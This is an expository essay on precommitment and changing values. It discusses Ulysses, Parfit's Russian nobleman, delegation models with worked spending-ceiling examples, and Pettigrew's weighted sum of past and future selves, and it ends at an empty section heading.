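Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose singing lured sailors into danger, so he told his crew to tie him to the mast and resist his attempts to get free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this use of force from incentives. An incentive gives the later self a reason to cooperate, while force takes away his power to do otherwise. Force is the more reliable safeguard against a change of values, since it works no matter what the later self cares about.

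The safeguard then depends on the people who enforce it. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In the story, it helps that Ulysses gave his orders with a clear head and will be himself again once the ship has passed the Sirens.

Helen's sister would have a much harder job. Suppose that before first visiting the community, Helen had entrusted her savings to her sister and told her to refuse if Helen ever asked for them back to give to a religious group. A year later Helen asks, calmly and articulately, after months of thought. Her sister can't expect the desire to pass, as Ulysses's crew could once their ship was out of earshot of the Sirens, or expect Helen to thank her for holding firm. She knows only that Helen's present wishes conflict with her earlier ones. Derek Parfit's Russian nobleman puts his wife in much the same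 position when he asks her to hold him to his youthful ideals.

Even if Helen were grateful afterwards, her gratitude would not settle the matter. Schelling recalls a film of *Moby Dick* in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down, against his pleas, while the blacksmith cauterises the stump of his leg. Schelling at first thought this an easy case, because in Ahab's place he would have thanked the sailors afterwards. He then began to wonder what that proved, since people who are not in pain may be siding with the Ahab who survives. The difficulty is worse when a person's values change. If Helen's sister gave in, the devout Helen would thank her, but this would be self-ratification, meaning approval of a change on the basis of values that the change produced.

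A guardian can also change. Gandhi's friend might start taking the pills himself, or decide that the new Gandhi has a point. *Ulysses Rebound* (Rothwell, 2025) discusses a remark by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron about a drinker who gives his car keys to a friend. The arrangement depends on the friend's judgment, so the drinker doesn't fully control it. A time lock would carry out the original plan more reliably, but it would also keep Helen from her savings when she needs them for an operation. Schelling lists other emergencies that people would not have planned for, such as a smoker who bound himself to quit and then learns that he is terminally ill.

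Even a steadfast guardian may have no good reason to keep refusing. Schelling points out that the recipient of a promise can always release the person who made it, so a tearful Gandhi might persuade his friend to call off the arrangement. In 1982 an American who checked into a weight-loss farm could not legally bind the management to keep him there once he asked to leave. Schelling considers contracts under which a person could not release the other party from the duty to restrain him, with an inspector to find out why he was screaming. He also thinks somebody needs an interest in enforcing the arrangement. Helen's sister would have one if she could keep the savings whenever Helen broke the rules, but she might then say no to the operation.

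### Delay and repeated consent

A less drastic safeguard is to make the later self wait for what she wants. The delay usually applies when she asks for something irreversible, such as signing over a house. Whoever would carry out the request has to wait, but every option stays open to an agent who is patient enough. Schelling mentions legislatures that read a bill twice before passing it, and he imagines a law requiring people to ratify every contract three times, at set intervals. For private use, he suggests giving notice before a relapse, with the right to withdraw the notice.

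A waiting period works well against passing moods. Someone who wants to join the foreign legion on Friday night, after a rejection, may have lost interest by Monday. Waiting does much less against a lasting change in values, because the new values will still be there when the period ends. If Gandhi has to wait a month and confirm his decision three times before the sixth pill, the 95 percent Gandhi will still take it.

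Helen had already hesitated for months before her vow, and a longer delay would not have given her money or somewhere else to go. It might have helped to delay the gift of her savings instead, and to have her spend the wait somewhere else. If she still wanted to give the money away after three months in her old flat among her old friends, her wish would at least not depend on the company at dinner. She might still spend those months just counting the days until she could go back.

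### Trials and expiry dates

Some changes can be tried temporarily. Suppose Gandhi's pills wear off after thirty days. He can take five, live as a 95 percent pacifist for a month, and then decide as his original self, with a reasonably accurate memory of how he behaved. If he remembers hitting someone, he will probably turn down the next offer.

A trial of this kind needs a review date and a reviewer whose values are not the product of the trial. If the pills don't wear off, the 95 percent Gandhi will review himself and be quite satisfied. So the agent should arrange, where she can, to return to her original values before the review and to resume the change only if she then chooses to. A written record also helps, because a reviewer who relies on memory may underestimate how much she has changed, as the students in the study by Molouki and colleagues did.

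Many important changes can't be tried temporarily. No one can become a parent for six months to see how it goes. Even when someone can go back, their circumstances may have changed. A man who spends a trial year in a monastery, for example, may go home to find his old job gone, and miss the friends he made there. It is also easy to spoil a trial by doing something permanent partway through, as Helen did when she gave away her savings.

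An expiry date ends an arrangement unless somebody renews it. Whether this protects the agent depends on what expires. Suppose the friend holding Gandhi's possessions has to return them after ten years unless Gandhi renews the agreement. If Gandhi drew the line in the wrong place, he will eventually be free of it. But Gandhi decides whether to renew the agreement that restrains him, so at 95 percent he will let it lapse and take another pill.

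An expiry date would work better on Helen's vow than on a safeguard. If she had vowed obedience for one year at a time, she would have had to choose it again every year and could have left by doing nothing. When a safeguard expires, doing nothing removes the protection. But if Helen had become devout, she would have renewed even a yearly vow gladly, and if she had no money, she might have renewed it despite wanting to leave.

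### Limits on speed and on causes

Gandhi could agree to take no more than one pill a year. This limit doesn't rule out any final set of values, but it gives him more opportunity for course correction, which is the ability to slow, stop or redirect a change while it is under way. It also restricts how much he can change in one lifetime, because taking all hundred pills would take a century. Someone has to ration the pills, because otherwise he will take the next year's pill early.

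Slow change is harder to notice, however. People notice when a friend changes completely over a summer, but few notice the same amount of change over thirty years. A Gandhi who changes slowly, and compares himself each January with the previous January, will always find that he is much the same. A limit on speed is therefore more useful with a fixed point of comparison. Without one, the extra time may only make the change more comfortable. He might write a letter to his later self that describes what he cares about and lists the kinds of change he would and wouldn't accept.

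A limit on causes restricts what may change a person's values, regardless of how far or how fast they change. For example, Gandhi might accept any change that comes from argument or experience and refuse any that comes from a pill. He would then refuse even the first pill, rather than waiting until the sixth, and give up the money. But he could still reason his way out of pacifism altogether, so the rule allows more change than it first seems to.

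A rule that permits argument and forbids pressure is difficult to apply, because a change in values rarely has a single cause. Helen listened to arguments about faith and had real religious experiences, but she was also tired, short of money and surrounded by people who all agreed with one another. The rule will hardly help her unless somebody can tell whether argument or pressure persuaded her. It may also rule out changes that people would welcome. If Charlie applied Gandhi's rule to his own pills, he would have to refuse the cure for his depression.

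### Protecting the ability to reflect

An agent can protect her ability to think about her values and act on her conclusions without protecting any particular value. In practice this means keeping things like a little money, time alone and friends who are not involved. Suppose Helen had decided before her first visit never to give away her last six months' living expenses, and to spend one weekend a month with her sister. The trigger would be any step that breaks these rules. The rules would still have allowed her to adopt all of the community's beliefs, pray all day and live there until she died.

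This would have protected her when the community asked for the vow, because she could have afforded to leave. It also avoids much of what is wrong with freezing her values, since it doesn't assume that the ones she had as a young reporter were correct. And it addresses both parts of being trapped, because the money gives her the means to leave and her sister might help her keep some motive to do so.

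These safeguards make reflection possible but do not ensure it. Helen can keep her savings and see her sister every month without ever asking herself a serious question. Gandhi's case is worse, because his pills do not impair his thinking. He could reflect carefully and consult his friends before each pill, and still take it. Safeguards for reflection help people whose surroundings stop them from thinking, but they do little for someone who thinks clearly from values that have already changed.

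Safeguards that preserve a way out are not neutral between values. A person might believe that some goods, such as deep faith or a lifelong marriage, only come to those who stop keeping a way out. She would see even keeping six months' expenses in a separate account as a small betrayal. An earlier self who insists on the account has taken a position on whether she should keep a way out, even though she meant to leave that question open.

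| Safeguard | What triggers it | Who acts | What stays open | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary with a stake | Crossing a clear line | The later self, to avoid the loss | Everything short of the line | The later self stops valuing the stake, gets a better offer or obeys without caring |
| Third party who holds the key | A request that the earlier self told the guardian to refuse | The guardian | Whatever the guardian has no instructions to refuse | The guardian changes, gives in or enforces a mistake |
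| Delay and repeated consent | A request to do something irreversible | The agent, at several dates, and whoever must wait | Everything, later | The new values outlast the delay |
| Reversible trial with a review date | The review date | The agent, ideally after returning to her starting point | Going on or going back | The change leaves traces, or the changed self does the reviewing |
| Limit on speed or causes | Too fast a change, or a forbidden cause | The agent or whoever controls the cause | Every destination in principle | Slow change escapes notice, and causes are hard to separate |
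| Protection of the ability to reflect | A step that would remove money, time or outside contact | The agent or a trustee | Every value compatible with keeping a way out | She never uses the ability, or uses it from values that have already moved |
| Expiry unless renewed | A date | Whoever may renew | Letting go by doing nothing | The later self drops a safeguard she still needs, or renews a commitment out of dependence |

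### Constitutions as a comparison

Many writers have compared this kind of self-binding to a political constitution. Constitutions often entrench certain rules, making them harder for a legislature to change than ordinary laws. Jon Elster's book *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes Spinoza, who thought kings followed the example of Ulysses when they told their judges to ignore any royal command that broke established law. Rothwell reports that the economist Friedrich Hayek thought of a constitution as Peter Sober binding Peter Drunk.

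Entrenchment usually comes with a procedure for amendment, so it constrains change without forbidding it. Voters can change an entrenched rule if enough of them want to for long enough. A single person can't assemble a majority, because only one of her selves is present at a time. The closest she can come is to require herself to reach the same decision on several dates, or to persuade a few people she chose beforehand. Constitutions can also protect deliberation itself. According to notes on *Precommitment and the paradox of democracy*, an essay by the political theorist Stephen Holmes, later generations safeguard the procedures of democratic debate by accepting an inherited constitution. Helen's monthly weekend with her sister has a similar purpose.

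Elster came to doubt the comparison. In 1979 he suggested that an electorate uses periodic elections to protect itself against its own impulsiveness, but he later called this a mistake. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) credits his friend, the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had remarked that people in politics never try to tie their own hands, only those of others. Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his old view. He adds that Ulysses put wax in the rowers' ears as well as binding himself.

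He also doubts whether a constitution can bind anyone. James Madison, a framer of the American constitution, warned against trusting to "parchment barriers". A written rule needs someone to enforce it, just as Gandhi's oath needs a friend who is prepared to destroy his possessions.

The worry about binding others is more troubling. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over the living, and why a minority should be able to block an amendment. A later self might similarly object to rules that an earlier self made without knowing what she would come to care about. Rothwell thinks this complaint assumes too much, because people can have commitments they never chose. Gandhi's position is simpler in one respect, since he agreed to the boundary at five and collected the $5 million. But if the 95 percent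 Gandhi says that a stuck-up goody-goody signed the agreement and that he himself would never have done so, he is making the same complaint as a citizen born two centuries after ratification.

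## How much freedom should the earlier self leave to the later one?

Gandhi can choose his limit in advance because he will learn nothing between the first pill and the sixth that affects where it should be. Most people who bind themselves will later learn something relevant. A woman of thirty who limits what she may spend at fifty doesn't know whether she will be ill by then, or have four children to support. Her later self will know, but may also want things her younger self would disapprove of. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1950s, mostly in research on saving, and in simple cases they can calculate how much freedom the earlier self should leave.

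### Broken plans and open options

The economist Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considers a man who plans his spending years ahead and gives less weight to pleasures the further off they are. If he discounts every year of delay at the same rate, he will keep to his plan. But Strotz suspected that most people mind a delay more when it starts now than when it starts later. Such a man resolves to start saving next month, then puts it off again when the month comes. If he foresees this, he can precommit, or he can choose the best plan that he will actually follow. Strotz had his own salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, even though this meant giving up interest. He thought people didn't precommit more often because they were uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, which also made them willing to pay to keep their options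 open.

Kreps (1979) formalized this wish for options in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*. Ahn and Sarver (2013) illustrate it with a diner who doesn't know whether she will want salad or steak, so she may prefer a menu with both to a menu with only one. Kreps showed that someone who ranks menus like this behaves as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. An extra option never makes a menu worse for her, whereas Strotz's saver may pay to remove one.

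People can only keep options open for tastes they have thought of. Ahn and Sarver analyse agents who completely overlook some of the tastes they turn out to have. People may often overlook their future values in the same way, if they underestimate how much their values will change. Someone who does this will leave her later self too little freedom, even by her own standards, because she sees no use for more.

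### A minimum level of saving

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, put the two wishes into one model. A man has a fixed sum to divide between spending now, c, and saving, k. His earlier self wants to maximise the average of

θU(c) + W(k)

but his later self makes the choice, and maximises

θU(c) + βW(k)

U and W measure how good the spending and the saving are for him, and θ is how much he needs money now. β is at most 1, and a lower β means he is more tempted to spend. Only the later self knows θ, and no outsider can verify it, so the earlier self can't write a contract that specifies what to do in each case. He can only remove some of the options before his later self chooses.

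The main result is that the earlier self should set a minimum level of saving. Suppose the later self's need, θ, is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, and β is 0.8. The later self then acts as though his need were a quarter greater than it is. If his need is 1, he spends what the earlier self would want him to spend with a need of 1.25. That is too much, but a need of 1.25 is possible, so the earlier self can't rule out that the spending is justified. If his need is 1.4, he acts as though it were 1.75, which is more than the maximum of 1.5. The earlier self can forbid spending at that level because it is never justified.

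The minimum should take effect sooner than this, at the level of need where what the later self asks for would suit the average of all needs from that level up. In this example that level is 1, because when his need is 1 he acts as though it were 1.25, the average of the needs between 1 and 1.5. Below 1 he chooses freely, and above it he saves the minimum however great his need is. The best minimum rises as temptation gets stronger.

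A minimum is the whole of the best arrangement only under a condition on how likely the various needs are. Write F(θ) for the probability that the need is θ or less, and f(θ) for its density. Then

F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ)

must not fall as θ rises, up to the point where the minimum binds. Roughly, greater needs mustn't become rare too abruptly. The condition holds if all needs are equally likely, and for almost any distribution if temptation is weak enough. Where it fails, the earlier self can do better by also removing some options in the middle. Most of the people who would have chosen them then have to spend a little less, while only a few spend more.

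In *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, Ambrus and Egorov corrected two of the original results. They showed that the best arrangement can involve "money-burning", or making the later self waste some of the money, and that this can happen when his need is greatest. The result about when a simple minimum is enough was not one of the two they corrected.

### A worked example

A simpler version of the problem can be solved with school algebra. Suppose Rosa, who is thirty and well paid, plans to give away whatever she doesn't need. She thinks that at fifty the right amount to spend on herself, beyond basic costs, could be anything from nothing to $100,000 a year. This amount is θ, in units of $100,000, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. At fifty she will know θ, but she will want to spend θ + b. Her loss, by her standards at thirty, is the square of the difference between what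 she spends and θ.

If she fixes her spending in advance, the best amount is 1/2, and her average loss is 1/12, the variance of θ. If she leaves herself completely free, she always overspends by b, and her loss is b².

She could instead set a ceiling, c. When θ is below c − b, she spends what she likes and loses b². When θ is higher, she spends c and loses (c − θ)². Averaging over all values of θ gives

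L(c) = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³] / 3

As she raises the ceiling, this changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)². The rate is zero when c = 1 − b, and the loss is then

b² − (4/3)b³

This holds for b up to 1/2. The ceiling binds whenever θ is above 1 − 2b, and the average θ in those cases is 1 − b, which is the ceiling. So Rosa, like the saver, picks the amount that is right on average for the cases where she won't let her later self choose.

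| Later self's bias, b | Loss if frozen at 1/2 | Loss with full freedom | Best ceiling | Loss with that ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

If Rosa expects to want to spend $20,000 a year too much, she should let herself spend up to $80,000. When the bias b is small, the ceiling hardly improves on full freedom. Full freedom is better than freezing her spending when b is below about 0.29, and the ceiling is better than both when b is below 0.5. From 0.5 on, the best ceiling limits her spending whatever her needs are, so she might as well freeze it at $50,000.

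This example comes from the literature on optimal delegation, which Bengt Holmström began in the 1970s and Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano extended in 1991. They had in mind a boss deciding how much to leave to a better-informed manager. Jia (2026), in *Random Cap*, credits Kováč and Mylovanov (2009) with showing that the ceiling is the best possible rule when all values of θ are equally likely.

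Jia also shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose Rosa will need either $40,000 or $90,000, with equal chances, and will want $10,000 more than she needs. The best ceiling is $90,000, but under it she will spend $50,000 when she needs only $40,000. If she instead allows herself only exactly $40,000 or exactly $90,000, she will always choose the amount she needs, because it is closer to what she wants. The later self can therefore use everything she knows even under a rule that looks strangely rigid.

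Even a later self with a large bias can be trusted with some decisions. Suppose Rosa will overspend on travel and on her house by at least $50,000 each, and her needs for the two are unrelated. If she must set a separate rule for each, she should fix both budgets at $50,000. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) has a better rule, which is to set only a total limit of $100,000 and let her later self divide it as she likes. This halves her loss, from 1/6 to 1/12. Because she is equally biased towards both, the way she divides the money reflects her knowledge rather than her bias.

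### When to decide

Rosa can also choose when to make a decision, particularly one that she can't undo, such as giving away a house. A model of value drift on the Effective Altruism Forum deals with this problem. In each period, a new decision-maker either makes an irreversible decision or leaves it to the next, though someone must eventually make it. Later decision-makers know more about the world, but their preferences have drifted. For each decision-maker, the loss from a mistake or a difference in preferences is proportional to its square. The model is about generations, but the same reasoning applies to one person at different ages.

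If knowledge keeps accumulating, a planner who counts everyone's dissatisfaction equally will prefer a later decision, other things being equal. Without a planner, the decision may come too early. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Rosa's ignorance would cause a loss of 10 if she decided at thirty, 6 at forty and 2 at fifty. Suppose also that a decade of drift between the self who judges and the self who decides causes a loss of 3, and two decades cause a loss of 12.

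| Age at which she decides | Loss as judged at thirty | Loss as judged at forty |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | – |
| 40 | 6 + 3 = 9 | 6 |
| 50 | 2 + 12 = 14 | 2 + 3 = 5 |

At thirty, Rosa would like to leave the decision to her forty-year-old self. But at forty she will prefer to wait until fifty, which at thirty she considers the worst outcome. So she decides at thirty, when she knows least, because she can't trust herself to stop waiting. Another researcher, commenting on the model, notes that small, certain changes every year may therefore be a stronger reason to act early than a drastic but unlikely one. The thought experiment about Gandhi's pills raises much the same problem.

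The result depends on several assumptions. If losses were proportional to the distance instead of its square, people would either delegate fully or decide at once. The model takes drift as given, so nobody can reduce it, and what people learn doesn't affect what they want. The planner treats all preferences as equally valid, which rules out moral progress. Earlier decision-makers also can't constrain later ones. This last assumption is the easiest to drop for a single person, who has the safeguards described earlier. If Rosa could bind herself to decide at forty, she would lose 9 instead of 10.

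### If the size of the bias is unknown

In the worked example, Rosa knew exactly how her later self would differ from her. Suppose instead that she knows the size of the change but not its direction, and may become either extravagant or stingy by $20,000. She can require herself to spend between $20,000 and $80,000. If she becomes extravagant, she will never want to spend less than $20,000, so the lower limit won't affect her. If she becomes stingy, she will never want to spend more than $80,000, so the upper limit won't affect her. Her loss is 0.029 either way, the same as if she had known the direction.

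She does worse if she doesn't know the size of her bias. If she sets a ceiling of $80,000 and her bias turns out to be 0.4, her loss is 0.088, so freezing would have been slightly better. If her bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, the average is still 0.2, but the best ceiling falls to about $72,000 and her loss rises from 0.029 to 0.044. As long as the ceiling is at least as high as the largest possible bias, the best ceiling is one minus the square root of the average of b², where b is the bias. Squaring gives large biases more weight, so doubt about the size is a reason for a lower ceiling.

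The earlier self may not know how likely the different values of θ are. For this case, *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. Among fixed rules, full freedom is best for a bias of up to 1/2, and freezing at 1/2 is best for anything larger. No compromise does better, because any rule that responds to what the later self knows exposes the earlier self to the full bias for some value of θ.

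He and colleagues find that a lottery can do better. With b = 1/2, Rosa could spend exactly $25,000 with probability 1/3, and otherwise choose anything from $50,000 to $100,000. This reduces her worst average loss from 1/4 to 3/16. With b = 0.2, even the best lottery only reduces it from 0.040 to 0.039, which hardly seems worthwhile.

The best lottery stays the same if Rosa knows only the largest bias she might have. The choice between fixed rules also stays the same, because the worst case is always the largest bias. Caution therefore doesn't necessarily favour flexibility. If Rosa can't rule out a bias of more than 1/2, and insists on a fixed rule and on preparing for the worst, she will again choose freezing.

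### If part of the change is insight

All these calculations measure loss by what the earlier self thinks right. This is reasonable for the saver, who wanted to save before he was tempted and may well want to again afterwards, but much less obviously so when values change. Shefrin (2025) observes that economists who speak of changing utility functions typically mean that people appear to change their minds over time, for example by continually putting something off. Helen's case is different because she stopped wanting to be a sceptical reporter.

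Suppose Rosa at fifty wants to spend $20,000 a year more than her younger self would have approved of. She says she has learned that her frugality hurt her children, who never had a holiday with her. If insight accounts for the whole $20,000, the correct amount is θ + 0.2 and her later self has no bias. But insight may account for only half of the increase, and a taste for good hotels for the other half.

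| Rule, with b = 0.2 | Loss if none of b is insight | Loss if half is | Loss if all is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at 1/2 | 0.083 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Ceiling at 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.015 | 0.021 |
| Full freedom | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0 |

The ceiling is the best of these rules only if little of the change is insight. It does worse than full freedom once insight accounts for more than a third of b, and this threshold is the same for every b up to 1/2. So it can make sense for Rosa to drop the ceiling even if she doesn't expect her later self to be mostly right. She could also raise the ceiling instead. If half the change is insight, the best ceiling is $100,000.

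Rosa cannot work out which column she is in from any record of what she spends, because at fifty she chooses θ + 0.2 in all three, as far as the rule allows. At thirty she would call the whole difference bias, and at fifty she may call none of it bias, but the later judgment may be only self-ratification.

The models avoid this problem by dividing everything about the later self in advance into information that both selves would accept as a good reason, such as an illness, and bias that the earlier self rejects. What Rosa learned about her children does not clearly fit either category. It is partly a fact about their childhood, which she might have accepted at thirty as a reason to spend more. But it also changed how much she cares about being with them compared with giving to strangers, and at thirty the same fact might not have moved her. She needs a value for b to calculate the ceiling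 from the model, and she can't choose one without deciding how much of that change was a mistake.

Amador and colleagues apply their model to parents who set a minimum amount of schooling for a child. The calculation is the same as for the saver because it requires only a disagreement, whatever its source. For the same reason, it can't show that the parents are right about school.

Strotz asked at which date a person should be sovereign over his own life, and thought the question hard to answer because someone over time is like "an infinity of individuals". In practice, he suggested trusting people's present judgment about how to divide their money between future dates, as long as none of those dates is close. This makes sense for temptation, which is strongest when the date is near. But although Rosa at thirty isn't tempted by the hotels she could stay in at fifty, she also doesn't yet know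 her children.

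## Should the earlier self or the later self have the final say?

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagines a young Russian in the nineteenth century who expects to inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should regard the man asking for her consent as only his "corrupted later self". By middle age he has lost his ideals, and he asks her to let him revoke the document.

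The wife has good reasons to refuse. The young man was of sound mind, he foresaw this request, and she gave him her word. But her husband also has a strong case. He is of sound mind too, he is the one who will have to live without the estates, and most people think that whoever receives a promise can cancel it. Parfit compares him to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. If the general then tells them to retreat, the troops should retreat.

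Parfit supposes that nothing has clouded the husband's judgment in the way that craving clouds a smoker's, so his wife lacks that reason to refuse him. She can then think that her promise still binds her only if the man asking is, in some sense, not the man she promised. Parfit believes there is such a sense, because on his view being the same person over time consists only in physical and psychological continuity. Memories, intentions and traits of character connect a person to his past, and these connections can weaken. When they are weak enough, his wife can speak of a later self and treat the loss of the earlier one as in some ways like a death, after which nobody can release her from her promise.

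Parfit finds the wife's belief plausible. He thinks that talk of two selves expresses more of the truth, as she sees it, than simply calling them the same person, but he doesn't argue that she has to refuse.

Simon Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, reads Parfit as commending the wife's refusal, which is a stronger claim, and raises several objections to it. If promises belong to selves, one self can't make them on behalf of another, yet the young man is giving away land that his later self will inherit. Parfit himself gives some weight to the idea that a person can commit only his present self. The wife may also have changed over some twenty years and no longer be the self who promised. And if losing his ideals amounts to dying, she is the Russian's widow, but the document requires his wife's consent.

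Beck's most persuasive point is that the husband has changed only in part. He still has many of his memories, traits and projects, and his wife made her promise to the whole young man, not just to the socialist in him. He therefore keeps some right to release her. Beck thinks it is unclear whether this cancels what remains of her obligation.

Some of the example's appeal also comes from sympathy for the peasants. Suppose the young man had been a reactionary who expected to grow kinder, and had made his wife promise never to let him give away any land. Twenty years later, he wants to give some to the families who work it. Few readers would want her to keep her promise, although he foresaw the change just as clearly as in the original example. Anyone who answers the two cases differently is judging the ideals as well as deciding which self should prevail.

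### One self decides

Requiring endorsement on reflection doesn't settle whether the earlier or the later self should decide. Pettigrew points out in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021) that a contented addict endorses his preferences while he has them, whereas many people who become parents didn't endorse a parent's preferences beforehand.

One answer is that a person should act on her present values, since she has no others to act on. This fits a strict form of subjectivism, the view that a person's reasons come from what she cares about. According to Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, Parfit thought a major weakness of subjectivism was that it can't explain why future reasons should matter now. Shemmer thinks Parfit was partly right, because future reasons sometimes have authority over a present decision.

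In Pettigrew's example, Erik can pay an extra £50 into his pension scheme this month for a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip now but probably won't then, and it would be odd to buy it just because he likes rollercoasters today. A subjectivist can reply that Erik has cared about enjoying himself all along and has only misjudged the means. If so, his present values already favour keeping the £50. This reply works less well for Pettigrew's own decision about adopting a child. He currently prefers to spend time seeing his friends and helping at an evening club for disabled adults, but expects that as a parent he would prefer to spend most of that time on his child. He can't find anything he would value throughout that would explain both preferences.

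The rule that people should act on their present values also doesn't give the earlier self the final say. The Russian follows it both when he signs the document at twenty-five and when he asks his wife to revoke it at fifty, so it doesn't help her decide which self to obey.

The opposite answer is to defer to the later self, because that self has to live with the result. If Pettigrew adopts, he may spend decades as a parent and only a few more months as somebody who would rather not be one. But often there is no single later self to defer to, since the choice helps to determine what that self will value. Pettigrew imagines Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise above what the novel can meet, and she will wish she hadn't. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay as they are, and she will wish she had written the novel,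 which would have met them.

In other cases the later self approves either way. Helen, whom the community changed thoroughly, is glad that she joined, but she might have been just as glad of her independence if she had stayed away. Her approval after joining is self-ratification, and deferring to it would favor whatever process produced the most contented member. The later self's values can also change again. The Russian who has lost his ideals at fifty may regain them at seventy and be furious with his wife for having given in.

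A third answer is to ask which preferences one would prefer to have, an approach Pettigrew attributes to the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. In one of his examples, Giang values seriousness in everything but would like to care a little less about it and a little more about frivolity, like his friend Gail. He probably will if he spends more time with her. The approach works for Giang because he already wants to change. It doesn't help a person whose preferences about her preferences will also change, as Pettigrew thinks his own would if he adopted a child.

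### A weighted sum of selves

Pettigrew's idea of a person as a collective of selves leads to a compromise, in which the present self decides but also counts the values of past and future selves. In its simplest form, the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = w₁u₁(o) + w₂u₂(o) + … + wₙuₙ(o)

Here u₁(o) is how much the first self values outcome o, w₁ is that self's weight, and so on for the other selves. The weights add up to 1. If the person isn't sure what will happen, she multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. The future selves who count towards an outcome's value are those who would exist if it came about.

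Pettigrew's Aneri has to choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction, and the conservation job would suit her as she is. The police allow very little self-direction. She would find that frustrating at first, but she expects that the job would make her value conformity more, and that she would then fit it very well. Suppose, with numbers that are only illustrative, that conservation leaves her values alone and scores 10 with both her present and her later self. Police work scores 4 with her present self and 12 with the later one. If the later self has weight w, police work is worth

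4(1 − w) + 12w = 4 + 8w

This exceeds 10 only if w is more than 0.75. Her later self needs over three times the weight of her present self, because she would lose 6 by her present values and gain only 2 by her later ones. The score of 12 is also generous, because Pettigrew supposes that police work would suit the later Aneri only very slightly better than conservation suits her now. If the score were 10.5, w would have to exceed 0.92.

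Past selves can also count. Pettigrew suggests that a person may owe them something if their sacrifices put her where she is. In his example, Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, but she has completely lost interest and now wants to study physics. On the day a university offers her a place, some friends ask her to join their new band. Suppose her present and later selves both give physics 9 and the band 5, while her younger self would have given physics 1 and the band 10. The band scores higher overall only if her younger self gets more than 4/13, or about 0.31, of the total weight.

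Most people would give that younger self no weight, just as they ignore a man's childhood love of trains. But suppose Blandine can afford university only because her younger self lived on toast for years to save for recording time. It then seems less silly to think she owes that self something. If the younger Blandine made the sacrifice for the sake of the music, the older one may owe her a year in the band, but if she just wanted a good life later on, studying physics fulfils the obligation. Giving earlier selves influence in return for their sacrifices also lets people control their later selves. The young Russian could strengthen his hold on the older one by going hungry for his ideals.

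### Whose scale, and whose weights?

The sum makes sense only if a 12 means the same for one self as for another. Standard utility numbers don't guarantee this. They represent a person's preferences just as well if we double them all or add 5 to each, much as a thermometer can show Celsius or Fahrenheit. Aneri can therefore double or halve her changed self's numbers without changing any preferences. If she doubles them, the police job scores 24 with that self instead of 12, and wins with a weight of just over 0.3. If she halves them, it scores 6 and can't win with any weight.

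One way to set the scales is to give every self 0 for its worst outcome and 1 for its best. But this treats someone who cares mildly about everything like someone who cares passionately. If a man comes out of a long depression and cares how things turn out for the first time in years, the rule would hide that important change. A better method would be to find something both selves care about equally, such as avoiding a broken leg, and measure other values against that. This is probably good enough for Aneri, but it is harder to apply to a convert who comes to see even physical pain as an offering to God.

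Even on a common scale, someone has to choose how much weight each self gets. Aneri could count every year of her life equally. If she expects to work for thirty-five years and to adjust to the police within one, her later self gets about 0.97 of the weight, and she should join. On this method, a self who lasts long enough nearly always wins. She could instead follow Parfit's idea of connectedness and give less weight to selves who are less like her. Then a self greatly changed by the decision, such as a convert, would count for very little. Pettigrew argues that she must give some weight to future selves, because the decision affects them, and some to past selves to whom she owes a debt. He also thinks the present self may be entitled to a little extra, but he leaves the exact amounts open.

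That little extra weight can bring back the original problem. Suppose the young Russian rates giving the land away at 10 and keeping it at 0, while his older self rates giving it away at 0 and keeping it at 8. Each self counts the other's ratings but gives more weight to his own when he is the one deciding.

| Who decides | Weight of the younger and older selves | Giving the land away | Keeping it |
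|---|---|---|---|
| The younger self | 0.6 and 0.4 | 6 | 3.2 |
| The older self | 0.4 and 0.6 | 4 | 4.8 |
| Either, with equal weights | 0.5 and 0.5 | 5 | 4 |

He signs at twenty-five and asks to revoke at fifty, though he applies the same rule fairly both times. Equal weights would make him consistent. More generally, consistency requires each self to have a fixed weight, whichever self is deciding. With these scores, any fixed weight above 4/9 for the younger self would settle the matter in favour of the peasants. The older man could still ask why he should accept the weights his younger self picked.

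The philosopher Edward McClennen has proposed a fair bargain between the earlier and later selves. Michael Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, objects that a bargain needs two parties who can respond to each other. The younger Russian is no longer around to respond when the older one breaks the agreement.

### Values one can't yet imagine

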